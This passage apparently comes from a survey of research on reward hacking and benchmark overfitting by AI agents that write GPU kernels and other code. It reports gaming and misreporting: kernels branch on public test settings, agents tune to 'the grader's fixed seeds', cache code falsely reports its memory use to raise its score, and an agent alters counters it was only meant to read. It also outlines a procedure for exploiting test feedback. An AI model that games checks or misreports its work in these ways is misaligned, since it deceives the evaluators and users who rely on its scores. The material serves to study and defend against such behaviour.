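On KernelBench, the private test changes both the inputs and the setting, so it combines I − S, the loss from distribution shift, with S − U, the loss from incompatibility. Among the edits that Zhao and colleagues mention, specialising a kernel to a few array shapes risks distribution shift, while changing a global precision setting or disabling gradients risks incompatibility. During training, PyTorch records its calculations so that it can work out how to adjust the model. Disabling gradients stops this recording, which saves time and leaves the output unchanged, so the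 kernel passes the public test, but the model can no longer learn through that operation.

A single throughput figure cannot separate these causes. An evaluator could separate them by timing the kernel first alone, on arrays of the sizes the model uses, and then inside the model.

Measured speedups also depend on the baseline. TF32 is a calculation mode on Nvidia GPUs that gives up some precision for speed, so a kernel can appear faster just because it uses TF32 and the original code does not. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), a stricter version of the benchmark, compares kernels with PyTorch running in TF32. On average, no model's correct kernels were faster than this baseline, and the best, from GPT-5.5, ran at 0.88 times its speed. Some public gains on the original benchmark may therefore disappear against a TF32 baseline, even before anyone puts the kernel into a model.

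### When an honest speedup looks like reward hacking

A kernel can be correct, compatible and much faster than the original, yet barely affect the program around it. Amdahl's law gives the size of the effect. If a part takes up a share p of the running time and becomes s times faster, the whole program speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

For a kernel that takes 2% of the running time and becomes three times faster, this is 1 / (0.98 + 0.0067), or 1.014, so training speeds up by about 1.4%. The table shows how strongly the overall speedup depends on the kernel's share of the running time.

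| Share of running time | Kernel 3× faster | Kernel infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.014× | 1.020× |
| 20% | 1.154× | 1.250× |
| 60% | 1.667× | 2.500× |

Zhao and colleagues counted any private speedup of 1.0× or less as reward hacking, but timings vary from run to run. If the measured training speedup had a random error with a standard deviation of 2%, a kernel that really speeds up training by 1.4% would measure at or below 1.0× about one time in four. It would then be wrongly labeled as reward hacking, even though it served the true objective slightly.

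Amdahl's law can't explain most of the 73.8%, however, because it limits how much a faster kernel speeds up training but can't make training slower. If no kernel had harmed training, and timing errors were as likely to be too high as too low, at most about half of the kernels would have measured 1.0× or less. To reach 73.8% on the same assumption about timing errors, at least 48% of the runs must have produced a kernel that slowed training down or broke it. This estimate would be too high if the researchers rounded small gains down to 1.0×, or if they compared many kernels with one unusually fast timing of the original code.

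The label therefore covers several outcomes that need different responses. A kernel that breaks training needs to be fixed or rejected, whether or not the model exploited the test. A kernel that speeds up training by 1% may be worth keeping, but a developer who wants a faster model should work on a different part of it.

The Weco team changed the rule in a follow-up, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026). Under the new rule, a kernel counted only if it was more than 1.02× as fast on its own and either crashed in training or kept less than half of its speedup there.

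The paper doesn't make clear whether this rule measures "speedup" in training for the whole training loop or for the kernel alone, timed inside the loop. If it measures the whole loop, most legitimate kernels would fail. By Amdahl's law, a kernel that runs s times faster keeps half its gain only if it took up at least s/(s + 1) of the original running time. That share is 75% for a kernel three times faster and more than half for even a slightly faster one. If the rule measures the kernel alone, Amdahl's law doesn't apply and the rule is reasonable.

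The follow-up used a search loop to improve the code of a search agent. The loop rewrote the agent 99 times and accepted seven of the rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on 38 combinations of a kernel and a model to train, with Gemini 3 Flash writing the kernels. Reward hacking occurred on 21 combinations (55%) with the original agent and 12 (32%) with the final one. The rate was 39% for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years.

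One of the changes in the final agent is a reminder to the language model, in every code-writing prompt, that hidden data will decide its score. The researchers could not identify which changes lowered the rate. The rate would also fall if fewer kernels got past 1.02× on their own, so a lower rate doesn't prove that more of the speed survived in training.

The experiment also shows that the same score can be held out from one program and public for another. An agent saw only the public score while working on a task. But the loop that rewrote the agents selected among them by their private scores, so those scores served as the public test for the agent's own code. Srikanth and colleagues therefore compared the original and final agents on four other benchmarks that the loop had not used for selection. The final agent did better on all four. On ALE-Bench, its average performance score was 1,790,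 compared with 1,536 for the original.

### Asking the model to check itself

Zhao and colleagues also tried a simple remedy. At certain points in the search, they showed the model the history of code changes and public scores and asked whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it answered yes, later prompts included the warning. They tried this after a random 10%, 15% or 20% of steps, and also after every new best score. The table gives the share of runs that improved only on the public score, averaged over the three models.

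| When the model reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After every new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing every new best score had the largest effect on both benchmarks, but in opposite directions, possibly because a model can recognise some kernel tricks, such as disabled gradients, by reading the code. A route planner that happens to suit the public inputs may look sensible, and the history contains no private scores to check it against. That could explain why reviews failed to help on ALE-Bench, but not why the rate rose by 20 points there.

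The pattern on KernelBench is also hard to explain, since reviewing 15% of steps helped considerably while reviewing 10% or 20% did not help at all. A developer who picked 15% from this table would be choosing the best of several settings on the same tasks, and that setting could easily help less on new ones. The rate alone is also a poor guide to whether reviews work. If reviews made the model so cautious that it produced fewer public gains, the rate would fall without any improvement in training speed.

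Instructions not to cheat had a small effect in *BAITBENCH*, which plants shortcuts in three kinds of machine-learning task. In the first, each row of data belongs to an entity such as a user or device, and the same entities appear in the training data and the public test set. An agent can look up an entity's past values instead of learning the general pattern, but this fails on the held-out data, which contains only new entities. The second kind has near-copies of the public test rows in the training data, and the third has random labels that no honest method can predict. Across seven agents, judges classed 60.2% of runs as reward hacking under the basic instructions and 54.0% when a validity rule warned against such shortcuts. Most of the drop came from GPT-5.4, which went from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. Asking agents to judge the validity of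 each experiment as they logged it barely changed the rate (55.6% without the request and 56.3% with it). Testing only on new entities also assumes that the program will be used on new entities. For a company that only needs predictions for its existing customers, looking up their past values would be a sound method.

### Searches that can read the evaluator

A search can get information about its tests from its scores or from reading the code that computes them. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates these two sources and introduces EvoTrias, a search system that keeps the evaluator's code private.

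The task was to write a program that removes noise from a signal, such as a series of sensor readings. The evaluator scored each program on five fixed signals, using measures such as smoothness and tracking error. Ai and colleagues compared EvoTrias with CORAL, a system in which coding agents run the whole search, with one agent or four. In one condition, the agents could read the evaluator's code, and their instructions pointed them to it. In the other, the instructions forbade this and software blocked attempts to open the files. They ran each combination three times.

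The researchers then rescored the final programs on two new sets of signals. The same-kind set has 25 signals from the original five families, with new lengths, amplitudes, frequencies and noise levels. The shifted set has 20 signals from ten families, five of them new. It also varies the window size, a setting that the evaluator passes to the program, and adds other types of noise, such as spikes. Higher scores are better.

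| System | Evaluator's code | Original signals | Same kind | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | readable | 0.793 | 0.750 | 0.705 |
| CORAL, one agent | hidden | 0.664 | 0.646 | 0.639 |
| CORAL, four agents | readable | 0.789 | 0.756 | 0.711 |
| CORAL, four agents | hidden | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.731 |
| EvoTrias | readable | 0.803 | 0.745 | 0.721 |
| EvoTrias | hidden | 0.733 | 0.732 | 0.741 |

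Reading the evaluator raised the original score by 0.093 on average. The gain was 0.052 on signals of the same kind and only 0.009 on shifted signals, so about nine-tenths of it did not carry over to the shifted set.

When programs do worse on new tests, the new tests may simply be harder, a problem that complicated the ImageNet study. The runs with a hidden evaluator make that explanation unlikely here. Their programs had almost the same average score on all three sets (0.702, 0.698 and 0.704), so the new signals were probably about as hard as the old ones. These searches also used scores to choose among many candidates, but any overfitting from that selection was too small to see. On this task, reading the tests caused far more overfitting than being scored on them repeatedly.

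Reading the evaluator sometimes helped, because its code also explains what the user wants. With one CORAL agent, access raised the score by 0.066 even on shifted signals. With four agents, and with EvoTrias, access lowered that score by 0.020. Those losses are too small to rely on with three runs per condition. In another experiment in the same paper, three EvoTrias runs with a hidden evaluator averaged 0.760 on the original signals, compared with 0.733 in this experiment, and that difference is larger than the 0.020 loss.

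Ai and colleagues ran the same comparison on a geometry task, where a program must fit 26 circles into a square. Access to the evaluator changed the score by less than 1%. The evaluator scores the one arrangement the user asked for, so the program has no unseen cases to fail on.

### Two programs for the same signals

Ai and colleagues also published parts of two programs. One came from a single CORAL agent that could read the evaluator, and the other from EvoTrias with the evaluator hidden. Their scores provide values for the first two terms of the loss identity. (The differences use unrounded scores.)

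| | Evaluator readable | Evaluator hidden |
|---|---|---|
| P, original signals | 0.809 | 0.719 |
| I, same kind | 0.784 | 0.724 |
| S, shifted | 0.688 | 0.730 |
| P − I | 0.025 | −0.004 |
| I − S | 0.096 | −0.007 |

The program written with access to the evaluator lost 0.121 in total, and about four-fifths of that was due to distribution shift. The last term, S − U, is missing because nobody installed either program in a larger system.

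The first program did fairly well on new signals of the same kind because it chooses a filter by signal family instead of memorising the five signals. It measures features such as sudden jumps and how often the signal crosses its average level, uses them to guess which of the five families the signal belongs to, and applies a filter tuned for that family. According to a comment in the code, the agent tuned these filters "against the grader's fixed seeds", the numbers that determine the evaluator's random noise. A new signal from one of the five families still gets a suitable filter, but a signal from any other family gets a filter designed for a different kind of signal.

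Two other features of the program depend on details of the evaluator. The program uses a crude method for signals with fewer than 500 points, because the evaluator contains no signals that short. The same-kind set has none either, but the shifted set includes signals as short as 457 points. The program also sets its last output equal to the last noisy reading, which removes one of the evaluator's penalties without removing any noise.

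The second program uses the same method for every family. It estimates the noise level from the differences between neighbouring points, then estimates how quickly the underlying signal changes. It uses these estimates to fit a smooth curve with whatever window size the user supplies.

Ai and colleagues present these programs as illustrations. The programs come from different search systems, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of reading the evaluator. Someone whose signals all belong to the original five families would still get better results from the first program, which scored 0.784 on new signals of that kind, compared with 0.724 for the second.

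### A false report that raised the score

Fresh inputs exposed the problem with the signal filter, but they would not have exposed a fault that *VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2027) describes. The paper reports a 50-round search for code to manage a cache, a small, fast store that holds copies of recently used data. The code decides what to remove when the cache is full. The search scored the code by its hit rate, the share of requests that the cache could answer.

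The cache code also has to report how much memory it uses to track each item, because the simulator uses this figure to decide whether another item will fit. Several programs, including the one with the best score, reported 16 bytes per item while using up to 40. The simulator therefore let in more items than the cache had room for, and the hit rate went up.

This is a case of incompatibility, since the rest of the system relies on the report being accurate. New requests would also have produced an inflated hit rate, because the simulator would still have used the false figure. The evaluator needed to measure the memory independently. After Dwivedula and colleagues corrected the reports by hand, the best program still beat a simple policy of removing the oldest item first, by 1.2% to 13.7% depending on the data.

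The researchers also ran a coding agent ten times with free access to the simulator's code. Four of the resulting programs changed internal counters they were only supposed to read. Another contained a memory error that could crash the program, but the test data never triggered it.

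## GPU kernels that recognise the benchmark's settings

A kernel can check the settings it runs with, such as the size of its input, and use different code for different settings. Human programmers do this too, often for good reasons. But when a search loop tests kernels on only a few settings, improving the code for other settings doesn't raise the score. That code can stay slow, or even give wrong answers, while the public score keeps rising. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) measured how often this happens when nobody has asked the model to exploit the tests.

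### One held-out setting for each task

The study has 22 tasks for Apple's graphics processors. Ten are scientific computing tasks, such as simulating waves or moving particles, from an earlier paper, *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026). The other twelve are cryptography tasks, including hash functions and parts of zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing the information behind it. Each task has a working kernel to start from, three public settings and one held-out setting.

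In the scientific tasks, the held-out setting is a new problem size. For instance, the wave simulation has public cubes with 64, 160 and 192 points per side and a held-out cube with 128. In eleven of the twelve cryptography tasks, the change is larger, such as a different prime number for the arithmetic or a different distribution of data.

In each round of the search, the language model is given the task description, its previous attempt, the best kernel so far and the results of both, and it writes one new kernel. The test program runs the new kernel on the three public settings and calculates its speed on each as a fraction of the maximum the hardware could achieve. The score is the geometric mean of the three fractions, or zero if any answer is wrong. The new kernel replaces the current best only if it scores higher. After the last round, usually the tenth to fifteenth, Gallego ran the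 best kernel on the held-out setting.

Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each attempted every task once, and 65 of the 66 runs finished. In 53 of them, the final kernel was at least 1.05 times as fast as the starting one on the public settings. Of these 53 kernels, 37 also reached 1.05 on the held-out setting and 16 (30%) did not. Two of the 16 gave wrong answers, ten were slower than the kernel they started from, and four ran at almost exactly the same speed.

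The 30% figure is rough, with a standard 95% interval of about 20% to 44%, and even that range assumes that three runs on the same task are independent. Eight of the ten slower kernels lost only 3% to 12%. Timing noise or trivial edits may explain some of these smaller losses, since two heat-flow kernels in *Metal-Sci* that had gained nothing on the public tests measured 0.82 and 0.86 on the held-out size.

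### How the wins failed

Gallego examined each failure and assigned it a cause. The table gives one example of each, with speeds relative to the starting kernel.

| Cause | Wins | Example | Public | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tested settings got faster | 9 | Sumcheck, Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| Untested code gave wrong answers | 2 | Lookup proof, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5× | wrong |
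| The method suited only the tested data or sizes | 3 | Bucket sums, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| The hardware left no room to improve | 2 | Number transform, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.40× | 1.01× |
| The task description gave the setting away | 4 | Keccak hash, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4× | 15.7× |

The four kernels in the last row passed the held-out test, so they count among the 37 wins that transferred. The study's four types of benchmark-specific code therefore correspond to every row except the hardware row, which covers two harmless failures.

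Sumcheck is a procedure for verifying a very large sum without adding it all up. The kernel for this task multiplies values from d tables of numbers, where d, the degree, is 2 in every public setting. In its fourth round, Claude Opus 4.7 added a special case with this structure:

```
if (d == 2u) {
    // three multiplications, arranged by hand
} else {
    // general loop for any other degree
}
```

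The finished kernel ran 8.14 times as fast as the original on the public tests. It is slower than the original in the held-out setting, where d is 3, because it then runs the general loop, which the public tests never exercised.

The held-out setting also uses a different prime number, so the branch may not be the whole explanation. When Gallego repeated the run, the new kernel had no branch on d but was again slower than the original (0.89×). This time, the model had sped up multiplication only for the public prime. A general speedup was possible, since GPT-5.5's kernel was 10.1 times as fast as the original in public testing and 4.28 times as fast on the held-out setting.

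A kernel can also fail in this way without checking any setting. In another task, carry-less multiplication (binary multiplication without carries), Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared routine so that each GPU thread looks up partial products in its own 16-entry table. The public setting uses 128-bit numbers, so each thread contains three copies of the routine, and the kernel runs 2.10 times as fast as the original. The held-out setting uses 256-bit numbers and needs 15 copies, which no longer fit in the registers, the GPU's fastest storage, and the kernel runs at 0.34 times the original's speed. The larger numbers never appear in the model's ten rounds of reasoning.

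Gallego counts this as "fingerprinting", the paper's term for code whose behavior depends on which setting it is running. It is also a case of distribution shift, because the programmer tuned a routine for one workload and the user has a heavier one. The models had little reason to do otherwise, since their instructions defined the score as the average over the tested sizes, and their code raised that average.

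The largest loss of speed was on a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. GPT-5.5 wrote fast code for the public sizes and used a slow fallback for the rest. The number of steps in the fallback grows with the square of the length, so a line of 256 points needs roughly 65,000 steps, while a fast method needs about 2,000. The kernel was 2.95 times as fast as the original on the public sizes and 0.23 times as fast on the held-out size.

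The wrong answers seem to come from ordinary bugs in code that nobody had run. The lookup-proof kernel has to work with either of two primes, but the public settings use only the first. For the second, Gemini 3.1 Pro used a standard trick that replaces division with multiplication by a stored constant, and got the constant wrong by 5 in about nine billion. GPT-5.5 stored the correct constant, and its kernel was 27.2 times as fast as the original on the held-out setting. In the other case, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote versions of a statistical sampler for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions and used the 32-dimension version for any other number, including the 24 dimensions in the held-out setting.

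The bucket-sum kernel sorts points into buckets and adds up each bucket. In the public test, the points are spread evenly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave each bucket to a single thread that adds its points one at a time. In the held-out test, about 38% of the points go to one bucket, so most threads wait while one thread adds up that bucket. No setting indicates that the data are skewed, so the kernel could not have branched on one. Claude Opus 4.7 had a similar problem on this task, and its speedup fell from 8.36 to 1.18, which still counts as a win that transferred because it is above the threshold of 1.05.

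In the two harmless failures, the new kernels were better, but the held-out sizes left little room for a speedup. Gemini 3.1 Pro's number transform ran faster on small inputs, where arithmetic is the bottleneck. On the larger held-out input, memory is the bottleneck for both the old and new kernels. Claude Opus 4.7's wave simulation was 1.26 times as fast as the original on the public tests, but at the held-out size the original already ran at 97% of the hardware's limit.

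Many of the speedups that carried over to the held-out tests were substantial. Claude Opus 4.7's kernel for adding points on an elliptic curve achieved a 2.70x speedup on the public test and 2.71x on a held-out test with a different curve, because it reads everything about the curve from its inputs. On the sampler task, Gemini 3.1 Pro's kernel achieved a 10.7x speedup on the public test and 17.6x on the held-out one.

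With the two harmless failures excluded and the four kernels that had been given the answer included, 18 of 53 wins (34%) depended in some way on the benchmark's settings. This is close to the original 30%, but the group of kernels is different.

### Removing the held-out setting from the task description

The descriptions of three cryptography tasks included the held-out setting by mistake. One gave the held-out test's hash function, SHAKE128, and its parameters. Gemini 3.1 Pro's kernel contained a branch for exactly those values.

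To test the effect of disclosing the held-out setting, Gallego ran all three models on the three tasks again, once with the original descriptions and once with that setting removed. With the original descriptions, four of the nine kernels had a special branch for the held-out setting. After the removal, none of those four model-and-task pairs produced one, but GPT-5.5 wrote one on a hash-chain task, apparently because the held-out length of 32 bytes is the usual choice in a published standard.

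Removing the disclosure hardly changed the number of kernels that passed the held-out test, which went from seven of nine to eight of nine. On the two hashing tasks, the held-out setting uses the same core calculation as the public ones, so general kernels did well anyway. The third task is a number transform from Kyber, an encryption standard, with the prime from a related standard held out. On this task, GPT-5.5's kernel fell from 2.31 times the original speed to 0.68 times, which Gallego attributes to removing the disclosure. The other models' results on the task make that explanation hard to accept from one pair of runs. The table gives the held-out speeds, including those from the original study.

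| Model | Original study, disclosed | New run, disclosed | New run, removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.21× | wrong | 2.29× |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.96× | 0.54× | 2.17× |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.08× | 2.31× | 0.68× |

The first two columns come from the same models, task and description, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro's result fell from 3.96 to 0.54, so chance alone can evidently produce changes as large as GPT-5.5's. Two of the three models also did better without the disclosure. The experiment supports the claim that models write branches for settings they have read about, but it provides little evidence of how much disclosure inflates the held-out speed.

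Writing a separate branch for each possible setting can be reasonable. On one hashing task, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote separate code for all three sizes in the description and tuned each equally, and its kernel was also faster on the held-out size (1.06×). A kernel with fast code for the two standard primes would also suit someone who needs only those primes.

### How much feedback can inflate a score

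Gallego also proves a limit on how far repeated testing can inflate a score. Suppose an evaluator draws N test instances at random, independently of one another, and every program's score on an instance lies in a range of width B. A search tries one program after another and receives k bits of feedback in total, where a yes-or-no answer is one bit. Let Ĵ be a program's average score on the N instances, and J its true average over the distribution they came from. Then, with probability at least 1 − β, every program the search tries has

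J ≥ Ĵ − r, where r = B √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) ).

The proof extends the earlier correction for choosing among a thousand finished sorting functions to agents that rewrite their code after each result. An agent that receives k bits of feedback can see at most 2^k different sequences of feedback. For any given set of random choices by the model, the agent could therefore have written at most 2^(k+1) programs, counting those from earlier rounds. These possible programs are in principle fixed before the evaluator draws the tests, so the evaluator can divide the risk β among them.

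With B = 1 and β = 0.05, the formula gives these values:

| Bits of feedback, k | Test instances, N | r |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 15 | 1,000 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.59 |

The first guarantee is useless because no score can be off by more than 1 anyway. With 1,000 instances, 15 rounds of "better" or "not better" feedback could leave the true score up to eight points below the measured one. But 16 speeds reported at full computer precision contain over 1,000 bits, and the gap could then be 59 points.

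The study's loop reported three speeds per round, or about 1,920 bits over ten rounds. Each task had three test instances, but limiting r to 0.1 would take roughly 67,000 with that feedback, or about 530 if the loop revealed only whether each kernel had won. An evaluator can therefore get more use from the same tests by revealing less about them, which is the idea behind procedures such as the Ladder and the reusable holdout.

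A matching result shows that inflation of this size can really occur. It assumes that the instances fall into m equally common types and that programs can tell the types apart. It also assumes that, for any choice of types to favor or neglect, some program scores σ above a baseline on the favored types and σ below it on the neglected ones. A search can then exploit the tests in three steps:

1. It groups the types into pairs.
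2. For each pair, it submits a program that favors one type and neglects the other, and asks whether this beats the baseline. The answer reveals which type happens to be more common in the sample.
3. It combines the answers into one program that favors the more common type in every pair.

Over the whole distribution, the gains and losses cancel, so the final program is no better than the baseline. But if m ≤ N/4, its measured score is higher by at least (σ/8)√(m/N) on average. The search used m/2 bits, so the inflation grows in proportion to √(k/N), as r does. With 48 instances, 12 types and the largest possible σ, the average inflation after six yes-or-no answers is at least about 3 points out of 100, and in a simulation it was about 14.

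Kernels can easily tell types apart because the test program passes them their settings as inputs. The proof shows what a search designed to exploit the tests could do with the feedback, but the study doesn't show language models carrying out this procedure. The evidence of how models behaved comes from the 16 failures, which three models produced.

Both results are about selection, which is part of P − I. Like the earlier bound for sixty clean passes, they do not cover distribution shift (I − S), which caused most of the kernel failures. If an evaluator tested the sumcheck kernel on a million random inputs of degree 2, r would be tiny, but the kernel would still be slower than the original at degree 3. A person chose the three public settings, so a larger set chosen the same way could leave out the same cases, although Gallego treats the three as a very small sample from a wider range.

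### Settings that a model cannot guess

Gallego draws six design rules from the study, and the most important is to hold out settings that the model has not seen and could not easily list. Few primes are in common use for transforms like Kyber's, so a model can write a branch for each without any hint. There are many more possible input sizes, but the evaluator still has to avoid the obvious ones. Two of the scientific tasks held out grids with 192 and 1,536 points per side, and both sizes exposed kernels with special code for powers of two.

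Another theorem in the paper quantifies this. Suppose an evaluator draws settings at random and no single value has a probability above μ. A program that treats at most L named values differently can then inflate its score by at most 2σL√(μ/N) on average. If there are 100,000 equally likely sizes, 128 special cases cover very little of the range. The theorem does not apply to a program that divides the range into bands, such as sizes above and below 1,000. It also does not help with the bucket-sum kernel, which never checked a setting.

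The held-out test has to measure speed as well as correctness. The nine kernels that were faster only on the tested settings all gave correct answers on the held-out setting, so they would have passed a test of correctness alone, but eight of them were slower there than the kernel they replaced.

Rules in the task description did not prevent these failures. The sumcheck description prohibited hard-coding the settings as constants. Claude Opus 4.7's kernel complied by reading the degree d from its inputs, but then branched on its value. Specifying which degrees need to be fast would probably help the user more, though the evaluator would then have to hold out something else.

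Searching the code for branches on particular values takes little effort and would have found many of these kernels. It would have missed the carry-less multiplication, which has no such branch, and could not have shown that a constant was wrong. The remaining rules are to check descriptions for accidental disclosure and to report the cause of each failure along with the overall rate, since the 30% includes both harmless and serious cases.

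The study is limited to one chip, Apple's M1 Pro, and one run per model on each task. When Gallego repeated three of Claude Opus 4.7's runs, one succeeded again, one failed again, and the third, on carry-less multiplication, produced no speedup on the public tests. An AI auditor assigned the causes, and a second auditor that had not seen the first's answers agreed in 15 of 21 cases. Newer models have since replaced all three that were tested.

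### More shapes and more hidden cases

A year earlier, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) at Sakana AI had introduced robust-kbench, a benchmark that can test a kernel on many input shapes, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They checked that each kernel was correct in several settings but optimised its speed for only one shape, then timed it on shapes the search had not used. Two kernels for simple operations, layer normalisation and a small neural-network layer, lost speed on the new shapes, but a kernel for a block of ResNet, an image-recognition network, kept its advantage.

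The same team showed that flawed tasks can distort speedups even more. Their system was on average 3.13 times as fast as PyTorch across 200 KernelBench tasks, but only 1.49 times after they removed the tasks with known flaws. In some of the flawed tasks, the correct outputs were so small that the check could not distinguish them from rounding errors. A kernel that computes almost nothing could pass such a check at every size, so a held-out shape may not expose this kind of flaw.

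*CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger hidden test for kernels on Huawei's Ascend AI processors. It covers 53 operations, each with 20 public and 80 hidden cases that vary the shape, number format and other settings. For each operation, a kernel earns 20 points for compiling, up to 30 for correct answers and up to 50 for speed. The speed score depends on where the kernel's speed falls between that of an ordinary PyTorch version and a calculated hardware limit.

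Two papers report results on both the public and hidden sets: *CANNBot-CAKE* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), for the system CAKE, and *ForgeKernel* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), for the system of the same name. The systems ran on different chips, so the table is useful for comparing each system's public results with its hidden ones, but not for comparing the two systems.

| System | Public cases passed | Hidden cases passed | Public score | Hidden score |
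|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAKE | 1,060 of 1,060 | 4,167 of 4,240 | 79.3 | 78.0 |
| ForgeKernel | 1,060 of 1,060 | 4,185 of 4,240 | 82.3 | 79.3 |

The gaps in cases passed are small, at 1.7 and 1.3 percentage points, but they are not due to chance. If ForgeKernel's kernels had failed public cases at the rate they failed hidden ones, their chance of passing all 1,060 public cases would have been about one in a million. Either the public results influenced the kernels, or the hidden cases are harder.

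Although CAKE's average gap is small, its score on the most complex operations fell from 74.1 on the public cases to 63.3 on the hidden ones. On the simplest operations, it rose from 86.9 to 91.8. Pan and colleagues picked the best result for each operation separately on each set, so the public and hidden scores for an operation may come from different kernels. Gao and Pan led the work on both the benchmark and CAKE, so the hidden cases may not have been hidden from CAKE's developers.

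ForgeKernel scored three points lower on the hidden cases, although its average speedup over PyTorch was higher there, at 1.85 compared with 1.76. Failed cases explain at most about one of those three points, so the kernels probably also came less close to the hardware's limit on the hidden cases.

CANN-Bench's gaps may be smaller than those in the Apple study because it is harder to specialise to 20 varied public cases than to three similar ones. The hidden cases may also be more like the public ones than a new prime or degree would be. The published totals are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

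### New instructions on the processor

Changes in hardware can also make old tuning useless. *KERNELSHIFT* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested how well coding agents adapt to such changes, using 99 kernels for Arm CPUs. The agents wrote new kernels for successive sets of processor instructions, so the study measures how well a model can write for new hardware, not what happens when someone moves a finished kernel to another machine.

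An agent saw which input dimensions could vary, but not the sizes the benchmark used. It could make 40 calls to tools that compile, test or inspect its code, and the benchmark reported its best correct version. Although the sizes were hidden, the tests were not fully held out, because they helped to choose the code.

The researchers compared each kernel with an expert-written one for the same instructions. Moving from SVE, which processes rows of numbers, to its successor SVE2 changed the agents' speed relative to the expert kernels by 6% at most. With SME2, which works on two-dimensional tiles, three of the five models fell to between 41% and 46% of their earlier relative speed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed level, and Claude Opus 4.8 improved by 29%, though its results varied widely between runs. On one matrix multiplication, Claude Opus 4.8 used the tiles and reached 94% of the expert kernel's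 speed, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept to the older style and reached 6% and 5%.

Huang and colleagues also specialised some kernels on purpose. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 18 matrix multiplication kernels for the exact matrix shapes in two language models, and the researchers installed them in llama.cpp, a program for running such models. Timed alone, the kernels were about 1.5 times as fast as llama.cpp's own. Once installed, they made reading a prompt 1.30 to 1.57 times as fast and generating text 1.04 to 1.10 times as fast. The shapes were known in advance and would not change, so the user did not need code that worked well for others.

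## GPU kernels placed in working inference systems

The llama.cpp kernels kept much of their speed once installed, but they all performed one kind of operation, on shapes known in advance. A kernel with no arithmetic error can still fail in inference systems such as vLLM and SGLang, which companies use to serve AI models to users. These systems group requests into batches, split long prompts into pieces, compile the model's code and may spread the model over several GPUs.

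Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FastKernels*, measured how often this happens. Five agents spent about 6,900 hours writing kernels, and four of them produced kernels that were on average 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast as those in production use. Inside complete models, the average speedup was at most 1.25, even after the researchers had removed the kernels that broke a model. (An earlier version of *FastKernels*, from May 2026, has different figures. It tested three agents on the simpler tasks only, and the best reached 0.94 times production speed.)

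### Four levels and a matching interface

FastKernels takes its 384 tasks from 47 AI models, including language models, image generators and a program that predicts protein structures. The tasks have four levels:

- **Level 1:** 108 single operations, such as rescaling a row of numbers
- **Level 2:** 155 combinations of operations, such as attention and the matrix product that follows it
- **Level 3:** 74 complete layers or blocks
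- **Level 4:** 47 whole models

Code at each level imports code from the levels below, as it does in production, so the benchmark can run an agent's layer on top of either the production versions of its parts or the agent's own.

Each task also copies the interface of the matching module in a production library. For one component of the language model Mamba-2, for example, the benchmark's module and vLLM's take the same settings when created and the same input when run, so a developer can install a replacement by swapping one file. The matching interface rules out the simplest incompatibility, a function whose arguments don't match the code that calls it.

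To find realistic test inputs, Oliaro and colleagues ran the models on real requests and recorded the shape, number format and memory layout of every input to every module. The 11 models they used for scoring agents made 12.4 million calls, covering 87,700 distinct cases. For each operation, the benchmark keeps the smallest, the median, the largest and then the most frequent cases, up to five in total, which leaves 582 cases. These are the public evaluation set, because the agents could see them and run the tests while they worked. The held-out test is the complete model handling real requests.

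The shapes in the public tests are real, but the numbers inside them are mostly random, which matters when a kernel's work depends on those numbers. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks called experts and sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of them. Oliaro and colleagues studied one such layer with 128 experts. Random numbers spread the work more evenly than real requests did, while random tokens concentrated it more. Random tokens and real requests shared only four of their 16 busiest experts. The benchmark can replay recorded values for operations like this, but the published kernel-level results use synthetic ones.

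### Separating errors from normal variation

Two correct runs of the same model can give different outputs. Recompiling the model may change the order of its arithmetic and therefore the rounding. In a language model, a tiny difference can change one word and then every word after it. A test that required identical output would reject correct kernels.

FastKernels therefore measures how much the production system's outputs vary between runs. It runs the original model twice, compiling it from scratch the second time, and calculates a discrepancy d between the two outputs for each sample. For language models, d is the share of positions where the two runs would choose different next tokens given the same preceding text. Other kinds of model use other measures, such as the distance between two images. The threshold g is the larger of 0.001 and the 95th percentile of these discrepancies.

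The benchmark then compares the model containing the new kernels with the original and gives each output a correctness score C:

- C = 1 if d ≤ g
- C = (0.5 − d) / (0.5 − g) if d is between g and 0.5
- C = 0 if d ≥ 0.5

A model counts as valid if its average C is at least 0.9.

The image generator FLUX.1-dev hardly varies between runs, so its g is 0.001. With kernels from the agent AKO, it produced 1.24 times as many images per second, but the average discrepancy was 0.132. Treating that average as a single output gives

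C = (0.5 − 0.132) / (0.5 − 0.001) = 0.74,

which is too low, so AKO gets no credit for the speed. Kernels from another agent, KDA, made the model 1.22 times as fast with a discrepancy of 0.014. Their score is 0.97, and the speedup counts.

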